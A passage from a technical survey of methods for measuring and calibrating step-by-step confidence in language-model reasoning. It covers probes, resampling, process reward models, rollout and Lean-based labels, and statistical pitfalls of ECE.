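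They ran each example through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of the step. These came from the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. A separate linear classifier for each head tried to tell true steps from false ones, and the best reached 85% accuracy. The most informative heads were mostly in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues then joined the activations of the best heads into one long vector v and trained a final classifier on it:

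confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The targets are the observed accuracies of groups of similar predictions, rather than zeros and ones, to discourage extreme confidences. RLCM, by contrast, is a training method that trains a probe alongside the model.

On final answers, the probe was far better calibrated than the model's own statements. For Llama 2 13B on science questions, the probe's ECE was 0.018, against 0.194 for stated confidence and 0.223 for the average probability of the answer tokens. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labels and the other two were not. The token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.949 against 0.937), so much of the probe's calibration advantage over them may have come from getting the overall level of confidence right.

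Chen and colleagues used the probe to choose between candidate steps as the model reasoned, weighting the probe's confidence and the token probabilities equally. Llama 2 13B then solved 42.8% of a set of school maths problems, up from 39.9% with ordinary prompting. This is evidence that the probe can rank steps usefully, but they did not measure its calibration on the steps themselves. A probe can pick up whatever else distinguishes the true and false steps in its training data, such as style, so it needs to be tested again whenever the subject or the source of the errors changes.

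### Comparing the routes on the same kind of claim

Ishii and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for parts of the reasoning. They used 1,000 Japanese questions that require two or three facts, with an average of 2.2 reference triplets per question. GPT-4.1 marked the models' triplets against the reference, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 93% to 100% of the cases checked. The table gives the ECE of each method:

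| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number for the whole chain | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
| Stated number per triplet | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Phrase per triplet | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.491 |
| Resampling | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Token probabilities | 0.095 | not available | not available |

Resampling beat stated numbers for all three models, by the widest margin for Phi-4, a fairly small model. Token probabilities were best for GPT-4.1-mini, but for the even smaller GPT-4.1-nano they were worse than resampling (0.140 against 0.096). Liu and colleagues got poor results from token probabilities. The results probably differ because a triplet has a fixed form, so most of the model's uncertainty is about the fact, while a step in free prose can be worded in many ways.

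The paper says that confidence per triplet gives a lower ECE than confidence for the whole chain. That is true of resampling and token probabilities, but stated numbers did slightly worse per triplet for two of the three models and only marginally better for Phi-4. The chain-level confidence was a stated number, so comparing it with resampled triplets changes both the method and the size of the claim, and the lower ECE could come entirely from the method.

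Ishii and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they looked for correct answers that rest on false evidence. They used resampling to estimate confidence in both the answer and the triplets, and took the lowest triplet confidence as a warning sign. The AUROC rose from 0.59 with answer confidence to 0.74 with triplet confidence for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 0.65 to 0.84 for Phi-4. Measuring confidence in smaller claims therefore helps to find hidden errors, even if asking for more numbers doesn't make the numbers better calibrated.

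Temperature scaling can partly correct stated confidence, but it needs labelled examples. It reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini's stated numbers from 0.297 to 0.125, below the 0.139 of resampling. The phrases had the lowest ECE, at 0.054, but the worst Brier score of the five methods (0.227, against 0.186 for token probabilities), because they did little to separate true triplets from false ones.

### Words and internal signals disagree

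A reasoning trace contains expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", that could be used to estimate the model's confidence. Gani and colleagues tested how well the wording matches the model's internal state, using seven models and five datasets of maths, science, law, expert questions and puzzles in story form. They had a language model rate how decisive each step sounded, then compared the ratings with three internal estimates: DeepConf, the recurrent method of Mao and Venkat, and resampling from the prefix.

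Across steps, the rank correlation between decisive wording and internal confidence was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for the recurrent method and 0.163 for resampling. A correlation of 1 would mean that wording and confidence ranked the steps in the same order. DeepConf may have the highest correlation because both it and the decisiveness rating depend directly on word choice.

The internal estimates also disagreed with one another about the same traces. These are averages for two of the models:

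| Model and questions | Wording | DeepConf | Recurrent | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, olympiad maths | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| QwQ-32B, expert questions | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| QwQ-32B, story puzzles | 0.541 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.806 |

Each of the three estimates is the highest in one row. Differences in level come partly from scaling, since dividing by 8 was a choice, but scaling alone cannot change the order from row to row. Which model words its confidence more faithfully also depends on the estimate: DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher with two of them, and QwQ-32B scored higher with resampling. A paper that reports a model's "internal confidence" is therefore reporting the result of one method, and another method might lead to a different conclusion.

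Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.841 to 0.888 with the recurrent method and from 0.739 to 0.787 with DeepConf. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same fall in decisiveness, though its DeepConf score also dropped by about 0.09. Both models were trained to imitate the traces, so they may have picked up the hesitant style along with the reasoning method. Prompts that asked models to word their confidence faithfully had almost no effect on how well the wording matched internal confidence. Because decisiveness can fall without a drop in internal confidence, counting hedging words in a trace is a poor substitute for any of the four routes.

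### Models seen only through their output

Many commercial models provide neither activations nor token probabilities, and some do not allow a user to restart them in the middle of a trace. Stepwise Confidence Attribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, works from complete outputs alone. It samples 20 solutions to a question, keeps those with the correct final answer and asks how well each step matches something in them. In its simplest version:

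confidence of a step = average, over the correct solutions, of the step's best match in that solution

A separate model that judges whether one sentence implies another can measure the match, and the average match can replace the best one. The step can match any part of a solution, so the steps don't need to be in the same order.

A more elaborate version turns each solution into a graph of intermediate results and looks for the parts that correct solutions share. A small network learns to predict which steps belong to the shared part. After training on 2,000 graphs, the network can score a new solution without further samples or a known answer. It had the highest AUROC in seven of nine tests, with values from 0.58 to 0.81 across all nine. But its ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41, so the scores are better for ranking steps than as probabilities.

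The labels in those tests came from GPT-4o. When people checked 100 wrong solutions, the step with the lowest confidence was the actual error in 60% of cases for one model and 80% for another. On GPT-4 solutions written in ordinary prose, with human labels for each step, a simple matching version reached an AUROC of 0.82 and the graph version reached 0.66. The graph seems to help only when the model writes its reasoning in a structured form.

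Needing correct answers seriously limits the method, because they are often unknown. Liu and colleagues tried using the majority answer instead. On questions that combine several facts, the AUROC for Phi-4 hardly changed (0.661 against 0.662), but for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.647 to 0.573. The solutions selected by majority overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4 and only 28% for Llama. When a model is usually wrong, the majority answer can be a common mistake, and every step is then judged against it.

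### Choosing a route

When a user has only text access and little money, asking the model for its confidence in each step is the natural place to start. It makes sense to request the number together with the claim and to try a scale from 0 to 20. A histogram of the replies will show whether the model uses more than two or three values. If it does, a small labelled sample can be used to correct the overall level of confidence. If it gives nearly every step the same number, no correction will help and resampling is worth the extra cost, especially for a small model.

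Token probabilities work well for short facts in a fixed format, where they take almost no extra compute. For steps in free prose, they need to be checked against labels first, since they may give wrong steps higher confidence than correct ones. Resampling from the prefix works well for finding the first error in a trace, and resampling from the question for checking separate facts. Stepwise Confidence Attribution is useful when the final answers are known and the aim is to find out why some solutions failed, because it uses those answers directly.

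A probe best suits someone who runs an open model on many similar problems and can label steps once. When nobody can label the claims, the probe has to be trained on another subject. Resampling can show that the model is unsure of such claims, but not that a consistent answer is true. In that case, using two methods on the same steps is a simple precaution. A step that gets 0.95 from one and 0.4 from the other is worth checking, though the disagreement doesn't show which number is wrong.

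## Finding substitutes for step labels

To test step confidences or train a probe without knowing which steps are true, researchers use stand-in labels, which are imperfect substitutes for the truth. The five main sources measure different events and make different mistakes:

| Source | Event it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People label a sample | The step is true and follows, up to the first mistake | Doubtful cases drop out |
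| Rollouts | Prefix success, for the model that continues | Too high for false steps the model can repair, too low for true steps on problems it can't finish |
| Process reward models | Whatever their training labels measured | Overconfidence, especially on unfamiliar problems |
| Formal or program checks | The step follows from earlier ones | Sound steps fail because of a bad translation |
| Inference from a known answer | The step is true | Unreliable where the answer doesn't depend on the step |

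The remaining event, a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, needs none of these labels.

### Human labels on a sample

*ProcessBench* shows how much work careful labelling takes. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to school problems, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to the hardest olympiad problems.

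The discarded solutions probably include many steps for which a confidence near 0.5 would have been reasonable, so a low ECE on the remaining steps doesn't show that a model handles doubtful steps well. Experts also miss errors. In fewer than 1% of cases, they found no mistake in a solution whose final answer was wrong, and the researchers removed those solutions too.

### Rollouts and their noise

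To label a step with rollouts, one lets a model finish the solution several times from that point and compares its answers with the known correct one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual versions, for K rollouts:

soft label = rollouts that reach the correct answer ÷ K

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

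The soft label estimates the prefix success probability p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ K). If p is 0.5 and K is 8, the standard error is about 0.18, and the estimate is 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at the same p takes 100 rollouts per prefix, or 2,000 for a 20-step trace.

Looking only for the first error takes less compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM does this by binary search, repeatedly halving the part of the trace where the error could be. A trace of 16 steps then needs rollouts from about four prefixes instead of 16. But if the model recovers from an error, the prefixes after it look sound and the search moves to the wrong half.

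### Why rollouts overrate false steps

More rollouts reduce the noise, but as *SCAN* (2025) points out, they still measure how likely the model completing the solution is to reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a question about where cells produce energy, with a planted step that wrongly names the Golgi apparatus. A model may ignore the step and continue with mitochondria, correct it openly, or follow it to the wrong answer. In the first two cases, the rollout ends in the right answer and the false step gets credit for it.

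Strong models can do this because the prefix still contains the question, which they can often solve from scratch. Their success rate then mostly reflects how easy the question is. Some made-up success rates show what happens to hard labels based on eight rollouts:

| Model and question | Success after a true step | Chance of the label "true" | Success after a false step | Chance of the label "true" |
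|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, easy question | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 0.60 | 99.9% |
| Weak model, easy question | 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.05 | 34% |
| Weak model, hard question | 0.10 | 57% | 0.01 | 8% |

The strong model's labels are useless here, although its soft labels would still differ. The weak model separates true steps from false ones fairly well on the easy question, but on the hard one it marks 43% of the true steps as false. No single cut-off would work in all three rows, because the success rate is 0.60 after a false step in the first row and 0.10 after a true step in the last.

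How often a model recovers depends on the error and the question. Phan and colleagues saw frequent recovery from planted errors but little sign of it when no errors were planted. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer, and that recovery was harder on complex problems. Rollouts should therefore overrate false steps most on questions that are easy for the model.

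Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters. They trained process reward models on labels from rollouts, from a language model acting as judge, and from people, and then asked each model to find the first error in the *ProcessBench* solutions. The F1 score used there is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones:

| Training labels | Examples | School maths | Competition maths | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
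|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollouts did best on school problems and far worse than the others on the two olympiad sets. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollouts located the error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and flagged errors in more than half of the flawless ones. The fairest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels came from a different dataset, so part of their advantage may come from its problems or solutions.

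False steps are especially hard to detect in solutions that still reach the right answer. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. The two models performed almost equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions, a common test that counts only the final answer and so would not have revealed this weakness.

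Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% remained, and training on them worked roughly as well as training on all of the judge's labels. They also found that counting a step as correct if even one of eight rollouts succeeded gave better results than any stricter threshold. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps with only a few lucky successes behave like mislabelled false steps and harm training. The two findings are compatible, because leaving a doubtful step out of the training data is different from marking it false.

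### Process reward models as predictors of success

A process reward model needs no rollouts when it is used, and people often read its scores as probabilities of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this reading by sampling eight traces per question from six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then running eight rollouts from every prefix. The scores, mostly from the already trained 7-billion-parameter process reward model of Zhang and colleagues, tended to be well above the rollouts' success rates. The gap was largest for weak models and for problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

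Part of this gap comes from the choice of target. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to judge whether steps are correct, not how likely a particular model is to succeed. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error:

score − success of model B = (score − success of model A) + (success of model A − success of model B)

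Suppose a reward model trained on model A's rollouts scores a step at 0.9. From that step, model A succeeds 80% of the time and model B succeeds 30% of the time. The score's total error for model B is 0.6, of which 0.1 is the reward model's own error and 0.5 comes from using the score for a different model.

Park and colleagues corrected the scores separately for each model, using rollouts on 500 questions from the MATH training set. They fine-tuned a small number of the reward model's weights and had it predict three quantiles of the success rate, at 10%, 50% and 90%. For the quantile β, the loss is:

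β × (success rate − prediction), if the prediction is too low

(1 − β) × (prediction − success rate), if the prediction is too high

With β at 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18 and one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. Training therefore pushes the prediction down until only about 10% of the success rates lie below it. The table gives the ECE of the 50% quantile for four of the models:

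| Model that continues | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections did worse than fine-tuning, especially on the AIME. They adjust equal scores by the same amount, whereas fine-tuning can adjust a 0.9 on an easy question differently from a 0.9 on a hard one.

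The improvement is real, but the table overstates it in places. Llama 3.2 1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a constant prediction of zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. On MATH500, a version of ECE that gives every bin equal weight got worse for two of the six models, rising from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen2.5 7B. The "true" success rates are estimates from eight rollouts, and at a success rate of 0.5, sampling noise alone adds 0.031 to the average squared error. The 50% quantile is a median, which can differ from the probability of success. If three similar prefixes have success rates of 0, 0 and 0.9, the median is 0 although 30% of all continuations succeed.

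A corrected score can help to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 2 attempts if p is 0.9, 7 if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. Park and colleagues used the cautious 10% quantile for p and allowed at most 64 attempts. With uncorrected scores, the formula gave about one attempt per question, and Llama 3.2 1B solved 22.8% of MATH500. With corrected scores, it solved 46.2% using 64% of the maximum attempts, compared with 47.6% when every question got 64 attempts. Qwen2.5 7B used 23% of the maximum and scored 83.7%, compared with 85.4% at the full 64. On the AIME, the method saved at most 9% of the attempts because nearly every question looked hard. The formula makes it likely that the samples include a correct solution,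 but the reward model still has to pick it out.

Later work tries to describe the uncertainty in the success rate more fully. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses a method that ensures the 10% quantile of the success rate never exceeds the 90% quantile. This method was better calibrated than quantile regression where the original reward model already ranked prefixes reliably. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) predicts a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates, so that 4 successes in 8 rollouts can count as weaker evidence than 400 in 800.

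### A judge calibrated with 100 labelled solutions

If the target is correctness rather than success, a small number of human labels can go a long way. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. It answers questions such as "is step 3 correct?" with probabilities for the listed options and writes no text. The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because the order can affect the answer. They then adjust the probability p with two fitted numbers, a and b:

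confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b))

Here a stretches or compresses the confidences, and b shifts them all up or down. For the test on *ProcessBench*, the researchers fitted the adjustment on 100 labelled solutions and evaluated it on others:

| Judge | ECE, unadjusted | ECE, adjusted | Brier score, adjusted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI model | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
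| Process reward model of Zhang and colleagues | not given | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| Ordinary language model of the same size | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

All three judges have nearly the same ECE after the adjustment, so the fall from 0.073 to 0.011 is better evidence of the value of labels than of this particular model's quality. The model is better than the other judges at separating true steps from false ones, as its Brier score and AUROC show. For comparison, about 13% of the labelled steps are false, so a constant confidence of 0.87 would have a Brier score of about 0.116. Each of the 100 labels is a whole solution with about five labelled steps, so the fit used roughly 500 step labels.

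For whole answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether an adjustment fitted on maths also works in other subjects. It lowered ECE in all four they tried, but left large errors on code, where ECE fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Of the code answers to which the unadjusted model had given confidence above 0.9, only 74% were right. The researchers' explanation is that a model that reads code without running it can't identify which unusual inputs will make the code fail. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled code answers reduced ECE to 0.090.

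The adjustment also failed on hard maths problems that a smaller model mostly got wrong. The judge's average confidence on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A labelled sample therefore has to resemble the claims the judge will assess in difficulty as well as subject.

The same paper combines a judge with rollouts. The judge marked the suspected first error in 800 failed answers, and a small model tried to solve each problem again from just before and just after that step. Its success rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9% when the marked step was included, while including a randomly chosen step made little difference (9.1% and 9.7%). Comparing success rates before and after a step tests the step better than a single success rate does, because it removes much of the effect of the question's difficulty. But the comparison still can't detect a false step if the model always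 recovers from it.

### Formal and program checks

A computer can check some steps. A calculator can check whether 12 × 15 is 190, and running code on a set of tests shows whether it passes them, though it may still fail on other inputs. For proofs, the usual tool is Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs. Claude models wrote each step in both ordinary language and Lean. They did not see whether Lean accepted it, because a model that saw the results would repair its mistakes, and the researchers wanted those mistakes as examples. Lean's result for the formal version became the label for the ordinary-language version, and every step after the first failure counted as incorrect.

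An audit of the unfiltered labels found that most of the errors were sound proofs labelled incorrect. Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the steps that had failed were sound mathematics expressed badly in Lean. The researchers then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to be of this kind, but in each of the two largest remaining classes of error, the auditor had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. A pass in Lean is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure, and confidences fitted to such labels would be too low for sound steps that are hard to formalize.

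*FaithSieve* (2026) adds that a pass counts only if the formal statement covers the right step and means the same as the original sentence. When a step transforms an inequality, *Safe* (2025) formalizes it with the old inequality as a premise and the new one as the goal. This tests whether the step follows from the premise, not whether it is true. A false premise can make the test meaningless, because a contradiction implies every statement. For example, a prover that may assume 12 × 15 = 190, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic, can also prove that 160 + 5 = 155. LeanPRM avoids this problem by failing every step after the first error, but this also marks some true steps as false.

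Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained two 4-billion-parameter verifiers with the same method, one on the Lean labels and one on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. The Lean version did better on four of five tests but worse on *ProcessBench* (74.9 against 83.0). One reason is that any missing justification counts as an error in the Lean labels, while the experts who labeled *ProcessBench* counted it only if it affected the solution's validity. Four commercial models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on *ProcessBench* when simply asked to judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues reported 87.9 for the much older o1-mini, using a different prompt. So the remaining mistakes on this benchmark may partly be disagreements about what counts as an error.

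### Working backwards from the answer

A known final answer can also provide evidence about the steps without any rollouts. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, leave the text of a trace unchanged and attach a hidden true-or-false label to each step. They then look for the set of labels v that best explains the correct answer. A language model scores each set:

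score of v = P(v, given the question and steps) × P(correct answer, given the question, steps and v)

For a trace of three steps, the model might assign the labels "true, true, true" a probability of 0.4, but give the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 when those labels are attached. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.04. If "true, false, true" has a probability of 0.2 and raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.7, its score is 0.14. The second set of labels is the better explanation, even though the model initially assigned it a lower probability.

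A trace with 11 steps has 2,048 possible sets of labels, so the researchers search instead of scoring them all. The search chooses a starting label for each step in turn, and then tries 200 changes of a single randomly chosen label. It always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score with this probability:

(new score ÷ old score)^β

With β at 1, the search would move from a set at 0.14 to one at 0.04 about 29% of the time, which helps it escape from a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Such moves become rarer as β rises during the search.

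Kim and colleagues tested the search with four open models on traces in which they had made about half of the steps false. The table gives the share of step labels that were right, as a range over the models. The comparison column takes the best of four ways of simply asking the same model, which also saw the correct answer:

| Questions | Search | Best direct request |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic with invented categories) | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.69 |
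| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.70 |

Guessing would get about 0.5. The search works best where a false step is the negation of a true one, because the label "false" then restores the correct statement. In arithmetic, knowing that a subtotal is wrong doesn't supply the right one, so the label makes the correct answer less predictable. The researchers also tested the search on errors that Qwen3 4B made itself, with GPT-4.1 providing the reference labels. The search got 92% of the labels right on ProntoQA and 86% on CommonsenseQA, and every label right in 50% and 59% of traces, respectively. They report no such test for maths.

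The search needs the correct answer, which isn't available when a model is used on new questions. So Kim and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 ProntoQA examples and trained Qwen3 models to predict the resulting labels from the question and steps alone. On problems with shorter and longer chains than those in training, the 8-billion-parameter model got about 96% of the labels right, compared with about 66% when asked for the labels directly. In a separate experiment with reasoning that a 4-billion-parameter model had written, reversing the steps marked as false raised the share of correct final answers from 71.2% to 73.0%. These tests used the same kind of invented logic as the training data, so they don't show that the skill carries over to other subjects.

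The method assumes that more accurate labels have a higher joint probability with the correct answer. Kim and colleagues checked this by scoring all 128 possible sets of labels for seven-step traces. The correlation between a set's score and its accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of question. This is strong enough to guide a search, but the best-scoring set can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the question states that "numpuses" are not wooden and the correct answer is that Max is not wooden, but the search accepted the steps "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden" as true.

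The assumption is weakest where the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. *ProcessBench* found errors in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to school-maths problems, but in 32.2% of correct-answer solutions to OlympiadBench problems. In such cases, the answer provides little evidence that any step is false. The search also returns only a true-or-false verdict for each step. With β fixed at 1, the share of search time that a step is marked true could in principle serve as the confidence in that step. Kim and colleagues measured only whether the verdicts were right, so it is unknown how well calibrated this number would be.

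## Scoring confidence against unreliable labels

### Which steps to label

People who check a trace tend to start with the steps that look wrong, which makes the model look worse calibrated than it is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 steps a confidence of 0.9 and 900 of them are true. An automatic checker flags 100 steps, and half of those are false. Someone who labels only the flagged steps will conclude that the confidence is 40 points too high, although it matches the accuracy across all 1,000 steps.

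Choosing steps at random avoids this error. The sample can also favour suspicious steps, as long as every step has a known chance of selection above zero and each labelled step is weighted by 1 divided by that chance. In the example, one could label all 100 flagged steps and a random 90 of the other 900. On average, this would find 50 false steps in the first group and 5 in the second. Each of those 5 has a weight of 10, so together they count as 50, and the estimate is the correct 100 false steps in 1,000.

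*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weighting for forecasts about whether published studies will replicate. The project could check only about 250 results from a pool of 3,000 publications. Forecasters who guessed which studies would be checked might have neglected the rest. The remedy is to give every study some chance of selection and divide its payoff by that chance.

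Weights also matter when the sampling rule favours certain positions. For example, the 20-step samples that Gani and colleagues test always include the first and last steps and a uniform selection of the others. In a trace of 150 steps, the first and last make up 10% of the sample but only 1.3% of the steps. An estimate of calibration over all steps would have to weight each sampled middle step about eight times as heavily as the first or last.

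### Error bars from whole traces

Steps in the same trace are not independent, because one misread question can make several of them false. If each trace has m labelled steps and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is r, the variance of the average is larger than for independent steps by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose someone labels 20 steps in each of 50 traces, 90% of the steps are true, and the correlation r between labels in the same trace is 0.2. Dividing the 1,000 labels by a factor of 4.8 shows that they give only as much precision as about 208 independent ones, so the standard error is 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.9. Labelling two steps in each of 500 traces would reduce the standard error to 1.0 points, but the labellers would have to read far more text.

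The bootstrap gives error bars without an estimate of r. It draws 50 traces at random from the original 50, with replacement, and recomputes the score on all the labelled steps in those traces. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the error bar. If several traces answer the same question, it is better to draw questions instead of traces, because a hard question can cause errors in all of its traces. Two sets of confidences for the same steps can be compared by using the same draws for both and computing the difference in score for each draw.

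### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If a model assigns 0.81 confidence to half its claims, of which 71% are true, and 0.89 to the other half, of which 99% are true, both groups are off by 10 points. But in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.85, so ECE is zero.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. By chance, the share of true claims in a bin will differ from the average confidence even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps cannot cancel across bins. For n labels in a bin and a true probability p, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences all lie close to 0.8, with equally full bins:

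| Bins | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Sampling noise biases ECE upward, so an ECE of 0.10 from 100 labels is no evidence of miscalibration. The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias, because resampling adds more noise. A simulation can show how large the bias is by drawing an artificial outcome for each step, true with the stated probability, and computing ECE on these outcomes. The real ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it lies clearly above the range from many such simulations, with some extra margin if errors cluster within traces.

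The Brier score needs no bins, and its average over a random sample is unbiased. It also provides a check on published figures, because ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score for the same forecasts. For example, if the Brier score is 0.04, ECE is at most 0.2.

### Confidence at different depths

An average over all steps can hide large differences between early and late ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that the reliability of token-probability confidence depended on position in the trace. The best training method also depended on the stage. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output, gave the best estimates of a problem's difficulty before reasoning began. Supervised fine-tuning was best for deciding when to stop reasoning early, and reinforcement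 learning was best for combining finished answers.

The best source of confidence can also change when a model reasons. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and dataset, using models that take images as well as text. Without reasoning, token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of them. With reasoning, agreement between samples was best in 13. Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target also depends on position.

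Comparing depths can be misleading when different traces contribute to each depth. One case is the rise in ECE from 0.186 to 0.312 over eight steps in Zhao's test. The confidence came from the average log-probability ℓ of the tokens in a step:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ℓ + 1.5))

Since ℓ is never above zero, confidence cannot exceed 0.818, and a typical token probability of 0.9 gives 0.801. Confidence therefore hardly changes from step to step, and the outcome does not change at all because it is the verdict on the final answer. Most of the rise must then come from shorter traces dropping out. All 300 traces have a first step, but only 42 have an eighth (25 according to a second table in the paper). About half of the traces with an eighth step reached the right answer, compared with 63% of all traces. Comparing the first and eighth steps of the same traces would remove this effect.

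The ECE also depends on the formula. Leaving out the 1.5 ranks the steps in the same order but lowers the first-step ECE to 0.133, because the confidences, now between 0.475 and 0.5, happen to lie closer to 63%. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities raises it to 0.254. When Zhao repeated the analysis with ten equally full bins, the ECE at the eighth step rose from 0.312 to 0.357. Each bin held only two to four traces, so noise probably explains much of the difference.

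It is uncertain even whether confidences of about 0.81 were too high or too low. The model solved 63% of the 300 problems, which were a random sample from a test set of 1,319, so the confidences look too high. But Zhao's later results for the whole set imply that the same model solved 89.5% of it, which would make them too low. The difference between 63% and 89.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

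### Using the shape of a whole trace

The main finding of the same study concerns how the model's likely answer changes during reasoning. After each step, Zhao sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their answers, which is zero when all five agree and grows as they spread out:

entropy = −Σ (share of each answer) × log(share of each answer)

A three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and a four-to-one split has 0.50. A trace that goes from 0.67 to 0.50 to 0 becomes steadily more settled. One that goes from 0.50 to 0.67 to 0 also ends at 0 but rises first.

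In the sample of 300, entropy never rose in 221 traces, and 68.8% of those had the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right. On 500 harder problems, accuracy was 63.7% for traces with no rises in entropy, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

Longer traces have more chances to include a rise, but the relationship remained after Zhao controlled for length. Its size is less certain, because three more runs with different random seeds gave an average gap of only 9.1 points. Zhao also tried a simpler method, keeping the 73.7% of questions on which three complete solutions agreed most. It was slightly more accurate than the entropy method, at 70.6% against 68.8%, and used a little over half as many tokens. The entropy pattern is a useful warning about a trace, but it doesn't give a probability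 for any step.

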